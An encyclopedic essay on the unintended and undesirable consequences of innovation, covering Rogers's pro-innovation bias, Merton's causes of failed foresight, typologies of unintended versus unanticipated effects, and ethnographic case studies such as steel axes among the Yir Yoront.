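# Unintended and undesirable consequences of innovation, and why innovation research neglects them

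## What the claim says and where it came from

Innovation research is the study of how new products, methods and ideas come about, spread and make money. Since the early 1960s a small number of scholars, some of them leading figures in the subject, have argued that researchers ask how to get more innovation and spread it faster but rarely ask what harm it does. These critics call the harm the unintended and undesirable consequences of innovation, meaning effects that nobody aimed at and that are bad for somebody. The dispute is over whether innovation researchers study this harm and whether it matters if they don't, since hardly anyone denies that innovations sometimes do harm.

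### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Diffusion of Innovations*, a textbook by the American sociologist Everett Rogers. The fifth edition (Rogers, 2003) defines an innovation as an idea, practice or object that the people adopting it see as new, even if it is not new to the world. Boiling water is an ancient practice, but it was an innovation in the Peruvian village of Los Molinas, where a health worker spent two years urging families to boil their drinking water. Diffusion is the spread of an innovation among the members of a social system over time. Boiling water diffused very little in Los Molinas. The campaign persuaded only eleven of two hundred families, because local custom held that boiled water was for the sick.

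Consequences are the changes to a person or a social system that follow from adopting or rejecting an innovation. When large commercial growers in California quickly adopted mechanical tomato pickers, thousands of small growers who could not afford the machines had to stop growing tomatoes. The term covers both good and bad effects, including effects on people who never used the innovation. Rejection has consequences too. Peruvian villagers who kept drinking unboiled water often returned to the clinic with the disease it had just cured.

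Innovation studies is narrower than the study of innovations. Godin (2013), in *The Unintended Consequences of Innovation Studies*, describes it as the economic, management and policy study of innovation. He complains that its practitioners use "innovation" to mean a technological invention that a firm has brought to market, which excludes copying somebody else's invention. So Rogers would study the farmer who plants a new variety of seed, while a scholar in innovation studies would study the company that sells it.

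Rogers was criticising diffusion research, which grew up largely among rural sociologists. Later critics made the same criticism of innovation studies, but evidence about one field does not automatically hold for the other. Godin also points out that recent attempts to map innovation studies by counting publications exclude "societal" studies. If the researchers doing the counting have assigned work on social effects to other fields, then some of the silence about social harm in innovation studies results from how they defined the field.

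### Pro-innovation bias

Rogers (1983), in the third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, used the term "pro-innovation bias" for the assumption behind most diffusion research that everyone in a social system should adopt an innovation quickly and that nobody should alter or reject it. Researchers seldom stated this assumption, but it showed in what they chose to study. They learned a great deal about adoption but much less about people who rejected an innovation, stopped using it or adapted it, and they neglected to study campaigns to stop bad innovations, such as cigarettes, from spreading.

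Rogers had an example from his doctoral research. In 1954 he asked an Iowa farmer about a new weed spray, and the farmer described at length the unusual ways he used it. Rogers ticked "adopter" on the questionnaire because he had no category for anything else.

The field thinks this way partly because of research on hybrid corn. In 1943 two rural sociologists, Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, published a study of 259 farmers in two Iowa communities. All but two had adopted hybrid seed between 1928 and 1941, but the average farmer took about nine years from hearing of it to deciding to use it. Rogers judged the seed profitable for every one of them, so each year of delay meant lost income, and the sensible question was why they took so long.

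Other researchers then modeled their work on Ryan and Gross's. By one count that Rogers cites, Ryan and Gross were the first to use fifteen of the eighteen most popular concepts and methods in rural sociologists' research on diffusion. Later researchers adopted these tools and asked the same question about innovations whose benefits were far less certain. Rogers wrote that many people would do better not to adopt these innovations.

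Even hybrid corn had consequences that a study of adoption would not show. When Rogers went back to the Iowa data, he found that the earliest adopters had earned almost $2,500 more from the seed than the last ones. They had bigger farms and more years of high yields, and they sold at a better price until their neighbours adopted the seed and production rose. Everyone profited from the seed, but it widened the gap between rich and poor farmers.

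Rogers named other causes besides history. Much of the research funding came from change agencies, his term for organisations that promote innovations, and these agencies also consulted the researchers and might hire their students. Researchers can trace who adopted a successful innovation and when, but they find little evidence of failed ones. When they are free to choose a topic, they also tend to pick whatever is spreading fast, because it looks more interesting. Only the funding problem depends on someone having a stake in promoting innovations, and even a disinterested scholar who worked backwards from adoption records would end up studying successes.

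The meaning of the phrase has also changed. Later in the same book, Rogers applied it to the belief, common among people who promote innovations, that adopting them brings only benefits. The main group of later critics, at the Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki, uses it for the assumption that innovation is good regardless of its effects. These are different faults, because a researcher could sympathetically study why people reject innovations without measuring any harm.

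Rogers thought the bias was partly justified, because most diffusion programmes benefit most adopters. He also quoted J. D. Eveland, an observer of the field, who held that many innovations are good by almost any standard and that spreading them is close to a public duty. The assumption that an innovation is beneficial may be right most of the time, but a researcher who takes the benefit for granted has no reason to look for the exceptions.

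### From Merton to the "dark side"

The general idea is older than innovation research. In 1936 the sociologist Robert K. Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", an article about deliberate action of every kind and why people fail to foresee its effects.

Rogers directed the claim at his own field, research on the diffusion of innovations. In the first edition of his textbook, in a passage that Godin quotes, he remarked that researchers treated adopting an innovation as desirable and rejecting it as less so. In the second edition, in 1971, he and F. Floyd Shoemaker identified this bias as a fault of the field. By the third, in 1983, the diffusion literature had grown from 405 publications to 3,085, but Rogers reported that very little had been done about the problem. He gave consequences their own chapter and called for some studies with an "anti-innovation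 bias" to restore the balance.

The Hanken group took up the argument a quarter of a century later, in a project that ran from December 2008 to December 2012 and involved about twenty scholars from several countries and disciplines. Its core members were Karl-Erik Sveiby, Pernilla Gripenberg and Beata Segercrantz. In *Unintended and Undesirable consequences of Innovation*, Sveiby, Segercrantz and colleagues (2009) searched a large database for articles on the subject, found only 26, and surveyed authors about why there were so few. They based their framework on Rogers, Merton and stakeholder theory, which considers everyone who affects an enterprise or is affected by it. They concluded that scholars study the harms of innovation in other fields, using other theories. They call this a separation of discourses and consider it potentially dangerous for society.

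In a later book, *Challenging the Innovation Paradigm*, Gripenberg, Sveiby and Segercrantz (2012) begin by observing that people take "innovation is always good" for granted. Other chapters deal with the global financial crisis, the strain that new forms of organisation put on employees, and the rise in carbon emissions when information technology helps shift production to less efficient countries. Rogers had mostly looked at adopters and their communities, whereas the book puts more weight on effects outside the innovating firm. It argues that these effects reduce the net benefit of innovation to society and sometimes to the innovators themselves.

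In 2017 Godin and Dominique Vinck edited *Critical Studies of Innovation*, which Barbara Bok praised in a review for bringing out what the usual talk of innovation omits. In January 2021 the journal *Industry and Innovation* ran a special issue on the "dark side" of innovation. *The dark side of innovation* (Coad, Nightingale and colleagues, 2021), the editorial, introduces the issue with a reply to optimists about human progress. According to the book version of the issue, Alex Coad and Paul Nightingale are also editors of *Research Policy*, a leading journal of innovation studies, so by then the complaint was coming from inside the field as well.

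The claim that nobody worked on the subject had also become harder to defend. In the same special issue, Biggi and Giuliani reviewed the existing research on harm in *The noxious consequences of innovation*. They sorted it into five strands, ranging from the effects of new technology on people's work to the dangers of emerging technologies, though they called the field relatively recent. In a doctoral thesis from the same year, *Innovation Resistance*, Fornstedt (2021) still judged that research on science, technology and innovation mainly takes the side of innovations and firms. Research on harm has continued since, for example in *Unseen costs*, an editorial by Boschma, Fitjar and colleagues (2025) on inequities in the geography of innovation.

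### Four claims in one argument

These critics present four claims as a single argument. A reader can accept one and reject another, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Counting publications can test the claim that innovation researchers seldom study harms. The result depends on which publications count as innovation research, and on whether a search for "undesirable consequences" also finds work that uses terms like "pollution" or "side effects". The Hanken group itself accepts that biologists, medical researchers and environmental scientists study such effects. *Hanken – Beyond the pro-innovation bias* (2010), a statement of the project's aims, adds that nobody knows to what degree.

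*The cause is bias and interest.* The authors whom the Hanken group surveyed ranked two explanations highest: pro-innovation bias among researchers, and the vested interests of the agencies that fund them. The 2010 statement describes a vicious circle, in which researchers do not report harms, funders therefore see little point in paying for studies of harm, and even fewer studies appear. (The circle has gaps. The Hanken project itself received about €350,000.)

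Rogers attributed the neglect partly to the bias and partly to the difficulty of studying consequences. Consequences take years to unfold, and the field's standard method was a survey that questioned each person once. Adopters often do not know all the effects of what they have adopted. It can also be hard to tell whether a change in crop yields came from a new fertiliser or from a drought. And calling an effect undesirable is a value judgement, which a researcher from another culture may get badly wrong. If difficulty explains most of the neglect, longer studies and better methods would do more good than telling researchers to be less enthusiastic. Counting articles cannot show which explanation matters more, since both would lead to few articles on consequences.

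*The neglect does damage.* According to the 2010 statement, researchers give people who introduce innovations little practical guidance on undesirable consequences, so those people may cause avoidable suffering. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the neglect alone. Suppose a toxicologist publishes a paper showing that a new chemical is poisonous, and a regulator reads it and bans the chemical. The neglect by innovation scholars has then done no harm, and the separation of discourses looks like an ordinary division of labour. To show damage, a critic has to find cases where knowledge in one field didn't reach the people making the decision, or where nobody looked because researchers in each field left it to another.

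*People could foresee harms better than they do.* In 1983 Rogers made two statements about this, a few lines apart, that are hard to reconcile. He wrote that those who introduce an innovation should be able to predict its advantages and disadvantages, but seldom do. He also wrote that researchers can describe and classify consequences but cannot predict when and how they will happen. The Hanken group is more hopeful and blames the bias for limiting what decision makers can anticipate, though removing the bias would help only if the harms were foreseeable.

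Sveiby's account of the 2008 financial crisis, in slides from the Hanken School of Economics, shows how hard it can be to tell whether people miss consequences because of limited foresight or bias. Banks, investors and regulators had a lot of data about mortgage-backed securities, but the crash still surprised most of them. Sveiby argues that the new products changed how home owners behaved, so models built on past behaviour stopped working. That suggests a limit on foresight, but Sveiby also found that the industry ignored or dismissed the few people who criticised the basic design, which suggests bias. A fair test would compare predictions made before an innovation spread with what happened afterwards, and would include warnings of harm that never occurred.

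People concerned with advanced AI likewise ask whether AI researchers study the harm their systems may do, whether commercial interest discourages them from doing so, whether gaps in this research make the harm worse, and whether anyone can foresee it. Foresight matters even more to them because some of the harms they fear, such as losing control of a system more capable than its makers, might leave no chance to learn from the first mistake.

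## How consequences are classified

Scholars classify the effects of an innovation by whether anyone intended them, whether anyone could have foreseen them, who gains or loses from them, and whether they came directly from the innovation or through a chain of other changes. People often use the single word "unintended" to cover all of these distinctions. This causes trouble because a company that knew its product would hurt people deserves a different response from one that had no way of knowing.

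### Why foresight fails

Merton's 1936 article deals with purposive action, by which he meant choosing between alternatives with some aim in mind. The aim can be vague and the choice need not be rational. Merton did not equate unforeseen effects with bad ones, since some are welcome. *Accounting for Unintended Consequences in IS Research* (Benbya, Strich and Trieu, 2025) mentions a welcome one from health care, where the digital transmission of prescriptions gave pharmacists more responsibility and professional influence.

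Merton warned of two difficulties in studying consequences. One is showing that the action caused the effect. Strictly speaking, the consequences of an action are only what would not have happened without it. Merton asked how far Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol that had ended three years earlier, was to blame for the spread of organised crime in the United States. Gangs existed before the ban, so a scholar would have to estimate how much they would have grown without it.

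The other difficulty is establishing what people intended, because they may change their story afterwards. Merton's example is the rider who falls off his horse and announces that he was only dismounting. He thought organisations were easier to study than individuals because they usually have to state their goals, though not always truthfully. Failing that, an observer has to judge whether the action, the situation and the supposed purpose make sense together. Rogers saw the same problem in diffusion research. To call an effect unanticipated, a researcher must find out why people introduced the innovation, and later rationalisations may hide their reasons. Unlike the rider, a company whose product has done harm is tempted to present something it expected as an accident.

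Merton then listed the reasons people fail to foresee the results of their actions. The simplest is ignorance. In social life, the same action does not always have the same result, so a person may know the possible outcomes, and even the odds of each, without knowing which will happen this time. Sometimes so many circumstances interact that nobody could work out the result. Merton suggested distinguishing this from ordinary ignorance, and *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists complexity as a separate cause.

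Some ignorance is also reasonable, because gaining knowledge takes time and effort that people could spend on something else. Merton noted that an economy could not work if everyone in it were a social engineer. He did not accept this as an excuse for not thinking at all, but he pointed out that someone who waits for certainty never acts.

A company can act rationally by remaining ignorant of consequences that are very expensive for everyone else. For example, a company might be able to pay £50,000 for a study that has a one in ten chance of revealing an avoidable loss of £300,000. The study would save £30,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so the company does better without it. If the possible loss were £2 million, the study would save £200,000 on average and be well worth buying. But if the £2 million loss would fall on the neighbours and the company would not have to compensate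 them, the company would still have no financial reason to pay for the study.

Error is a separate cause, because a person can have the facts and still go wrong. Merton wrote that people may misjudge the present situation, draw the wrong conclusion about the future, choose the wrong action or carry it out badly. A common mistake is to assume that whatever worked before will work again. Habits usually do work, but they also stop people from noticing that circumstances have changed. The bankers in Sveiby's account of the 2008 crash made this mistake when they valued new securities by the past behaviour of home owners. Merton also counted it as error when a person fails to look at part of the situation, whether from carelessness or because they can't bear to.

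People may also want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider the other consequences of their actions. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest". He noted that people with a lot at stake have the best reason to study the situation carefully, but that strong desire tends to distort their judgement. The effects they overlook may be good ones, as with Adam Smith's investor, who seeks only profit but also increases the income of the whole society.

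Basic values can have a similar effect when people act from a sense of duty without considering the consequences. Merton's example, taken from the sociologist Max Weber, is that ascetic Protestants worked hard and spent little because their faith required it, so they grew rich, and their wealth undermined their asceticism. In innovation, a manager who launches a product to earn a bonus is following an interest, and would act differently if the bonus were taken away. An official who promotes new technology because he believes progress is good in itself is acting on a value, so removing a bonus would not change his behaviour.

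The last cause on Merton's list is the public prediction, which can change the behaviour of the people it describes. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer, but Merton argued that socialist agitation helped them to organise, which slowed the decline. More recently, according to Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences*, warnings of mass starvation helped to spur advances in farming that made starvation less likely. This makes it hard to judge people who warn about innovations, since a warning may look like a false alarm if people act on it and prevent the harm.

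Each of these causes calls for a different remedy. More research reduces ignorance, but it does little for a manager whose eagerness to launch keeps them from reading the report they already have. Merton promised a book on the subject, and according to Econlib he had written six hundred pages by 1991 without finishing it. His article explains why people fail to foresee effects, but unlike Rogers, he did not classify the effects of innovations.

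### Rogers's three distinctions

Rogers asked whether a consequence is desirable or undesirable, direct or indirect, and anticipated or unanticipated.

A consequence is desirable if it is functional for a person or a social system, meaning roughly that it helps the person or system to work, and undesirable if it is dysfunctional. The consequences of an innovation can be desirable for one and undesirable for the other. New varieties of wheat and rice brought higher yields and incomes to the farmers in India and elsewhere who adopted them, but Rogers wrote that this "Green Revolution" also led to fewer farmers, more migration to urban slums and more unemployment. Whether consequences are desirable can also depend on when a person adopts. The first buyers of pocket calculators, in September 1971, paid $249 for a model that could only add, subtract, multiply and divide, while a similar one cost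 $100 by late 1972 and less than $10 by 1981.

Rogers used the term "assumption of separability" for the belief that people can take the good effects of an innovation and leave the bad. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led Iran's 1979 revolution, for example, told the journalist Oriana Fallaci that he was not afraid of Western science and technology but feared what Western habits would do to the young. Rogers thought this assumption was usually wrong. He admired the Old Order Amish, a religious community in the United States, for refusing tractors. They understood that tractors would raise their yields but also make them dependent on outside dealers and create pressure for bigger farms.

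Rogers turned this into Generalization 11-1, that it is usually difficult or impossible to manage an innovation so as to separate its desirable consequences from its undesirable ones. A few cases can't establish a rule that broad. The two were separated in the case of leaded petrol, when refiners removed the lead and people kept driving. The rule may hold better for changes in social relations, which Rogers mostly had in mind, than for a poisonous ingredient that has a substitute.

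Direct consequences follow immediately from the innovation, and indirect consequences follow from the direct ones. Rogers gave the example of a tribe in Madagascar that had grown rice on dry land, moving on after each harvest, and then took up wet rice farming. In time a system of land ownership developed, differences in status appeared, the nuclear family replaced the extended clan, and tribal government changed. People choosing how to grow rice would have had little reason to consider the effects on government. Rogers wrote that indirect effects are especially hard to plan for. The causal problem that Merton described also gets worse with every link in the chain, because other events have had more time to interfere.

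Rogers defined anticipated consequences as changes that the members of a social system both recognise and intend, and unanticipated consequences as changes that they neither recognise nor intend. An effect that people recognise but do not intend, such as a harm they foresee and accept, fits neither definition.

He also distinguished an innovation's form, function and meaning. Its form is what it physically looks like and consists of, its function is what it contributes to people's way of life, and its meaning is how they perceive it, often unconsciously. Missionaries who gave steel axes to the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people in Australia, understood the form and function, and expected people to use the axes for cutting, like stone ones. But only men had owned stone axes, and women and children had to borrow them, so the axe was a sign of masculinity and of respect for elders. The missionaries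 gave steel axes to everyone, and old men ended up borrowing them from women and the young. In Generalization 11-3, Rogers concluded that the people who promote an innovation can anticipate its form and function more easily than its meaning.

His best-known claim about the three distinctions, Generalization 11-2, is that undesirable, indirect and unanticipated consequences usually go together, as do desirable, direct and anticipated ones. This is partly because indirect effects take longer to appear, so people are less likely to foresee them. People considering an innovation also ask friends who have tried it, and those friends can describe the immediate benefits but not effects that nobody has noticed yet.

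Harms may tend to be unanticipated because people who foresee that an innovation will harm them don't adopt it, so the harms that adopters do suffer are mostly the ones they missed. This explanation works only when the person who decides is also the person who gets hurt. A factory owner who expects a new process to pollute the river downstream may adopt it anyway, and the harm is then direct, undesirable and anticipated. So the generalisation should fit adopters better than bystanders. The evidence is discouraging even for the general rule. When de Oliveira and dos Santos Júnior (2016) classified the effects of a Brazilian open-data programme in *The Two Sides of the Innovation Coin*, most fell outside both of Rogers's groups.

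### Consequences for whom

Rogers knew that an innovation could hurt people who never adopted it. He suggested also classifying consequences by their effect on equality, since an innovation can raise a community's average income while most of the gain goes to a wealthy minority. But he wrote that whether a consequence is functional depends on how the innovation affects the adopters. Sveiby and his colleagues dealt with non-adopters more systematically.

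Sveiby and colleagues used stakeholder theory, which the management scholar R. Edward Freeman set out in 1984. In 1983, Freeman and a co-author had listed employees, customers, suppliers, funders and society among the groups for which a company is responsible. A researcher who uses such a list has to say for whom an effect is desirable, and to look for people who had no part in the decision. The Hanken researchers developed the framework further in *The Unintended and Undesirable Consequences* (Sveiby, Gripenberg and Segercrantz, 2012).

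The list can change how a case is judged. In his slides on the 2008 crash, Sveiby describes how securitisation, the packaging of loans into securities for investors, began in 1970 as a way to draw Wall Street money into mortgages, and was intended to benefit home owners. Mortgage owners and borrowers were later among those who suffered the unintended effects, along with banks, investors and the rest of society. An analyst who recorded only the first effects on home owners would have concluded that they benefited.

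Innovation can also affect people inside the innovating firm. According to slides about the Hanken group's book, Segercrantz found that formal procedures for software innovation alienated developers from their work, which affected the products they made. This harms the developers directly and everybody who uses the software indirectly.

The group argued in its 2010 statement that such harms reduce the net value of an innovation. Working out net value is harder than listing winners and losers. Suppose a new machine saves a thousand customers £10 each and eliminates one worker's £10,000 job. The gains and losses are equal in money, but few people would call the result neutral, and stakeholder theory does not by itself specify how much weight to give the worker.

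De Oliveira and dos Santos Júnior raised a different objection, that the 2012 version of the framework concentrates on what goes wrong. They argue that nobody can discuss cost-benefit while knowing only the costs or only the benefits. Their model includes both, and they draw Rogers's three distinctions as a cube whose eight corners represent the possible combinations. Stakeholders may place the same effect at different corners, and may move it over time.

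### An example with all eight combinations

An invented example shows how the combinations work. A company releases a navigation app that steers drivers around traffic jams. When the main road is full, the app sends them down Mill Lane, a quiet residential street. The example involves a driver who uses the app and a homeowner who lives on Mill Lane and does not drive. An effect is "anticipated" if the company foresaw it, whether or not the company wanted it.

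| Effect | Kind | For the driver | For the resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars leave the main road and go down Mill Lane | Direct, anticipated | Desirable: the journey is eight minutes shorter | Undesirable: there is noise and exhaust outside the window |
| On school mornings parked cars leave room for only one line of traffic, and everyone crawls | Direct, unanticipated | Undesirable: the short cut is slow | Desirable: nobody can speed any more, so the road is easier to cross |
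| The council closes Mill Lane to through traffic, as councils elsewhere have done | Indirect, anticipated | Undesirable: the short cut is gone | Desirable: the street is quiet again |
| Before the closure, the traffic pushes down house prices in the street | Indirect, unanticipated | Desirable: the driver, who has been looking for a home nearby, can afford one | Undesirable: the house is worth less |

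The four effects in the table fill all eight combinations because each is good for one person and bad for the other. The two distinctions in the second column describe how an effect came about and what the company knew, while desirability describes how the effect relates to a particular person. Someone who calls the effect in the first row "a desirable consequence" without saying for whom is judging it from the driver's point of view.

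Only two of the eight combinations fit Generalization 11-2. The driver's shorter journey is desirable, direct and anticipated, and the resident's loss on the house is undesirable, indirect and unanticipated. This is no evidence against Rogers, since the example was constructed to include all eight combinations, and he claimed only that his two groups are the usual ones. The example does show that the generalisation leaves out consequences such as the traffic, which is the resident's most obvious complaint and which the company foresaw before it released the app.

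Whether a consequence counts as anticipated also depends on whose expectations are considered. The company did not foresee that parked cars would block Mill Lane on school mornings, but the resident could have told it that they would. Benbya and colleagues recommend asking by whom an effect was unintended, in relation to what and for whom. The same questions are useful for foresight, because an effect that the company calls unforeseeable may be common knowledge among residents.

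### Foreseen but not intended

The company released its app to save drivers time, and it knew that the app would also cause noise in Mill Lane. Everyday English has no handy word for an effect that is foreseen but not intended. "Unintended" is accurate, but many people will take it to mean that the company did not foresee the noise.

Merton himself used "unintended" and "unanticipated" more or less interchangeably. In 1991 the sociologist Patrick Baert published a typology that kept them apart. As Benbya and colleagues summarise it, he sorted unintended consequences along five dimensions:

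- whether they affect individuals or society
- whether they are desirable, undesirable or neutral
- how they relate to the original intention
- how predictable they were
- whether they appear during the action or after it

Baert's scheme treats intention and predictability as separate dimensions, so it includes effects that people expected but did not intend. Other scholars have added further schemes. In *What are unintended and adverse consequences?*, Nescolarde-Selva, Gash and Usó-Domenech (2019) formulate four classifications, drawing on Baert, two other writers and their own ideas.

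In a 2015 article, the policy analyst Frank de Zwart argued for distinguishing "unanticipated" from "unintended" consequences. He complained that social scientists had largely replaced Merton's "unanticipated" with "unintended" and treated the two as synonyms, and so overlooked effects that people foresee but do not intend. His distinction gives the four categories in the table, with effects of the navigation app as examples.

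| | Anticipated | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | Drivers save time | Empty |
| **Unintended** | Mill Lane gets more traffic; the council closes the road | Cars crawl on school mornings; house prices fall |

The box for intended but unanticipated effects is empty because a person can hardly intend an effect they haven't thought of. De Zwart was interested in effects that are unintended but anticipated. Using "unintended" for everything in the bottom row puts the extra traffic in the same class as the fall in house prices, although the company anticipated only one of them.

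The confusion also affects what researchers do. *Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) summarizes de Zwart's argument that the confusion suits academics who study public policy. They can assume that policymakers did not know about a bad effect, and then write a paper that reveals it. But policymakers often know that a measure may do harm and go ahead anyway, so they learn nothing new from the paper. It would be harder and more useful to find out why they accepted the harm, and whether they had good reasons.

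De Zwart wrote about public policy, but his argument also applies to the neglect of harm in innovation research. If critics assume that innovators don't foresee the harm they do, the natural remedy is more research on consequences. For harms that innovators foresee and accept, the remedy may have to be a fine, a tax or a law that gives other people a say. The mechanical tomato picker in California might belong in either class, depending on what its designers expected to happen to small growers, which can't be inferred from the harm alone.

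*Differentiating Unintended Consequences from Unanticipated Ones* (Singh and Kotasthane, 2017) has since proposed a modified version of de Zwart's framework for policy work. Many researchers still do not distinguish between unintended and unanticipated consequences. Benbya and colleagues looked at articles on the unintended consequences of information technology in leading journals and found that only one defined the idea clearly. Most treated these consequences as outcomes that nobody intended, and often ignored whether anyone had expected them. Benbya and colleagues are also inconsistent, since they first describe unintended consequences as effects that people neither anticipated nor intended, then warn a few pages later against conflating the two.

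### Whether "unintended" is an excuse

Parvin and Pollock agree with de Zwart about the confusion, but they also argue that designers now use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss criticism.

They illustrate this with a conversation in a coffee shop, a composite of several they have had. An enthusiast for "smart cities", which use sensors and central computers to run urban services, explains how such a system could clear a path through traffic for ambulances. A feminist scholar points out that it would also allow mass surveillance, that hackers or a breakdown could disrupt a whole city at once, and that making the sensors uses up rare minerals. She adds that a faster ambulance is of little use to a patient who then has to wait a long time at the hospital. He shrugs and replies that there are always unintended consequences. When she presses him, he says that such problems are a matter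 for policy, and that hospitals have a separate budget.

He has not denied anything she said. Parvin and Pollock argue that the phrase lets a speaker acknowledge the harm while classing it as something nobody could have been expected to deal with. They call this the "angel trick", after the "god trick", the scholar Donna Haraway's term for claiming to see everything from nowhere in particular. An angel only carries out orders in a limited sphere. A designer who plays the angel admits to knowing about other problems but claims to have no power over them, which looks like modesty.

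They also notice that the excuse is one-sided. When an unplanned effect turns out to be good, designers are quick to take credit for it, much as Merton's thrown rider claims to have dismounted.

De Zwart's table resolves much of this. The enthusiast can use "unintended" as an excuse only if it suggests "unforeseen", and he plainly foresees the surveillance, since he seems to have heard about it before. Once the scholar puts surveillance under anticipated effects in the table, the enthusiast can no longer plead ignorance. He has to argue that faster ambulances are worth the surveillance, or that the city can limit it, and she can dispute either claim without proving that he wanted to spy on anybody.

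The table is less helpful for effects that designers did not foresee because they did not look. If the navigation company never asks anyone in Mill Lane about parked cars, the jams on school mornings really are unanticipated, and they go in the same box as an effect that no amount of study could have revealed. A company that wanted to avoid blame would then have a reason to ask as little as possible. To close this loophole, an analyst also has to ask whether the company could have found out with reasonable effort. Merton's point that knowledge takes effort to acquire is relevant here, since talking to residents takes a morning, whereas forecasting local house prices ten years ahead would take much more work and probably be wrong. Some classifications of AI risk also sort harms by whether anyone intended them, and analysts who use them need to ask the same question.

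Parvin and Pollock also raise an objection that no table of effects can settle, because it concerns which effects designers treat as their responsibility. They argue that ignoring the hospital waiting room when planning a route for ambulances is itself a deliberate decision. On Merton's strict definition, however, the wait at the hospital is not a consequence of the traffic system, since patients would wait with or without it. The wait is a reason to expect less benefit from the system and perhaps to spend the money on something else. This makes the objection a good criticism of the city's priorities, but it does not identify a harm that the designers caused. The surveillance is a consequence of the system, because the system makes it possible.

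Dividing up responsibility is a better defence for the enthusiast than the one Parvin and Pollock give him, but it works only if someone else is handling the problems his team leaves out. A team retiming traffic lights cannot also redesign health care, and it would never finish anything if it had to answer for every related problem. Large organisations also get work done by dividing responsibility. Parvin and Pollock would reply that someone has to be responsible for the problems that fall between departments, and that in their story nobody is. The enthusiast says that the city is waiting for direction from policymakers and must not fall behind other cities in the meantime.

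The word "unintended" is not always harmful. Parvin and Pollock concede that it lets people discuss and correct a problem without first agreeing on whom to blame, which may be the only way to get some designers to talk about it. The word also marks a real moral difference. Most people would think worse of a company that sent cars down Mill Lane to drive out the residents than of one that accepted the noise as a side effect. That does not mean the second company owes the residents nothing, since people often have to pay for damage they did not intend.

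The coffee-shop scene is a composite, so it shows how the excuse works but not how common it is. People with quite different aims also use the phrase "unintended consequences". According to Econlib, the idea that actions have unintended effects is the basis of many criticisms of government programmes, and *From Invisible Hands to Perversity* (Faust, 2025) describes the phrase as neoliberal rhetoric. A technology company can therefore use it both to excuse its product and to oppose a law regulating that product. In both cases it is fair to ask which effects the company means, who expected them, and who would have to live with them.

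## Case studies of single innovations

Anthropologists have studied the consequences of innovations more than any other group of diffusion researchers, according to Rogers. They usually live in a small community for months or years, so they can notice effects that nobody would think to ask about in a questionnaire. Other scholars have since studied single innovations just as closely, using official documents or interviews instead of a long stay.

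### Steel axes

The American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp did fieldwork from 1933 to 1935 among the Yir Yoront and neighbouring Aboriginal groups in northern Queensland. He took part in their daily life and, according to Rogers, went thirteen months without seeing another outsider. His 1952 article about their steel axes became a classic.

The Yir Yoront needed axes to get food, build shelters and heat their homes. They traded spears to other tribes for stone axe heads at seasonal festivals with elaborate rituals. Only men could own axes, but women and children used them most, which constantly reinforced the authority of older men.

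Missionaries handed out steel axes as gifts and wages, hoping to improve living conditions quickly. Older men distrusted the missionaries, so young men were more likely to take up the new axes, which helps explain why elders ended up borrowing them. Since people no longer needed stone axe heads, friendships between trading partners broke down and interest in the festivals declined. Some men prostituted their wives and daughters in return for the use of an axe.

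Older men lost authority. The overall effect on women is less clear, because some gained a tool of their own and others suffered sexual exploitation. Rogers writes that the Yir Yoront spent the time they saved on sleep, which disappointed the missionaries, and he treats this as a sign that the axe brought little progress. Earlier in the same chapter, though, he argues that researchers should judge an innovation's consequences by the culture of its users. By that standard, the axe may have been a great success for people who valued chopping firewood faster and having more time to sleep.

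Sharp also expected the Yir Yoront to abandon their beliefs and become anxious or apathetic. In their myths, each clan had its own totems, which could be animals, tools, parts of the body or emotions. Sharp listed more than 220 for one clan of about forty people. He concluded that the myths accounted for everything in the Yir Yoront world and left no room for European goods. The steel axe, he wrote, was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He thought that once people had abandoned their beliefs, missionaries could help them build a new culture.

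John Taylor, an Australian anthropologist who had read Sharp as a student, went to find out whether the old beliefs had collapsed. In *Of acts and axes*, Taylor (1984) compared life before the Edward River mission opened in 1938 with life there between 1968 and 1975, and found that the beliefs had not collapsed. In *Goods and Gods*, an article that also draws on fieldwork in 1988, Taylor reported that children and adults could still name their main totems without hesitation. Men still owned the axes, and women still had to borrow them.

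People had kept their myths by changing them. In one, two brothers take revenge on their neighbours by setting fire to a large grass shelter while everyone is asleep inside. In the version Taylor heard, the people who jumped out first, unburned, were white. He thinks somebody added this part to explain where Europeans came from. People changed their rituals too. They used to abandon a house after a death, but they couldn't once the government supplied prefabricated houses, so they developed a ceremony to make the house fit to live in again. It included dances from the old initiation rites. The large initiation ceremonies had stopped in 1946.

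Taylor argues that Sharp relied too much on one clan's list. If the other twenty-five clans had owned as many totems, the total would have been about 5,000, but Taylor could not collect lists nearly that long. He thinks totems are mainly labels for episodes in the myths, which justify each clan's claim to its land. On that view, the myths did not have to account for every object, so a new kind of axe did not threaten them. Taylor suggests that the anxiety Sharp saw was a passing worry about getting a regular supply of European goods. The people of Edward River solved that problem by inviting the Anglicans to set up a mission.

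The follow-up has gaps. Only some of the Yir Yoront had moved to Edward River, and the rest lived 65 kilometres to the south. Most of Taylor's evidence comes from their neighbours, although Sharp had studied several of those groups and Taylor argues that Sharp's prediction covered them too. The survival of the myths also does not prove that life was good. Taylor describes widespread drunkenness, violence and neglect of children and old people at Edward River, and does not try to explain their causes. Elders may also have lost authority in the 1930s and regained some of it later. Sharp's account is therefore better evidence that steel axes disrupted Yir Yoront society than that they ruined it.

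The Queensland government optimistically expected modern housing and routines to turn Edward River into an ordinary country town that could run itself, but in 1984 Taylor judged that this prediction was also failing.

### Snowmobiles

There had been a mission in the area since 1915, so Sharp arrived too late to observe life before European goods. Pertti Pelto, an anthropologist at the University of Connecticut, arrived before the innovation he studied. In 1958 he began living among the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in the far north of Finland, a few years before anyone there owned a snowmobile. He returned repeatedly over the next decade to observe and interview people, and he worked with a local assistant who had been the first Skolt to buy a snowmobile. Pelto published his book on the subject in 1973, and Rogers retells its story.

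In the district of Sevettijärvi, the Skolts ate reindeer meat, wore reindeer hides and travelled by reindeer sled. Families owned herds of roughly equal size. Children received reindeer as presents, including one for their first tooth, and couples received more at their wedding, so each new household started with a small herd.

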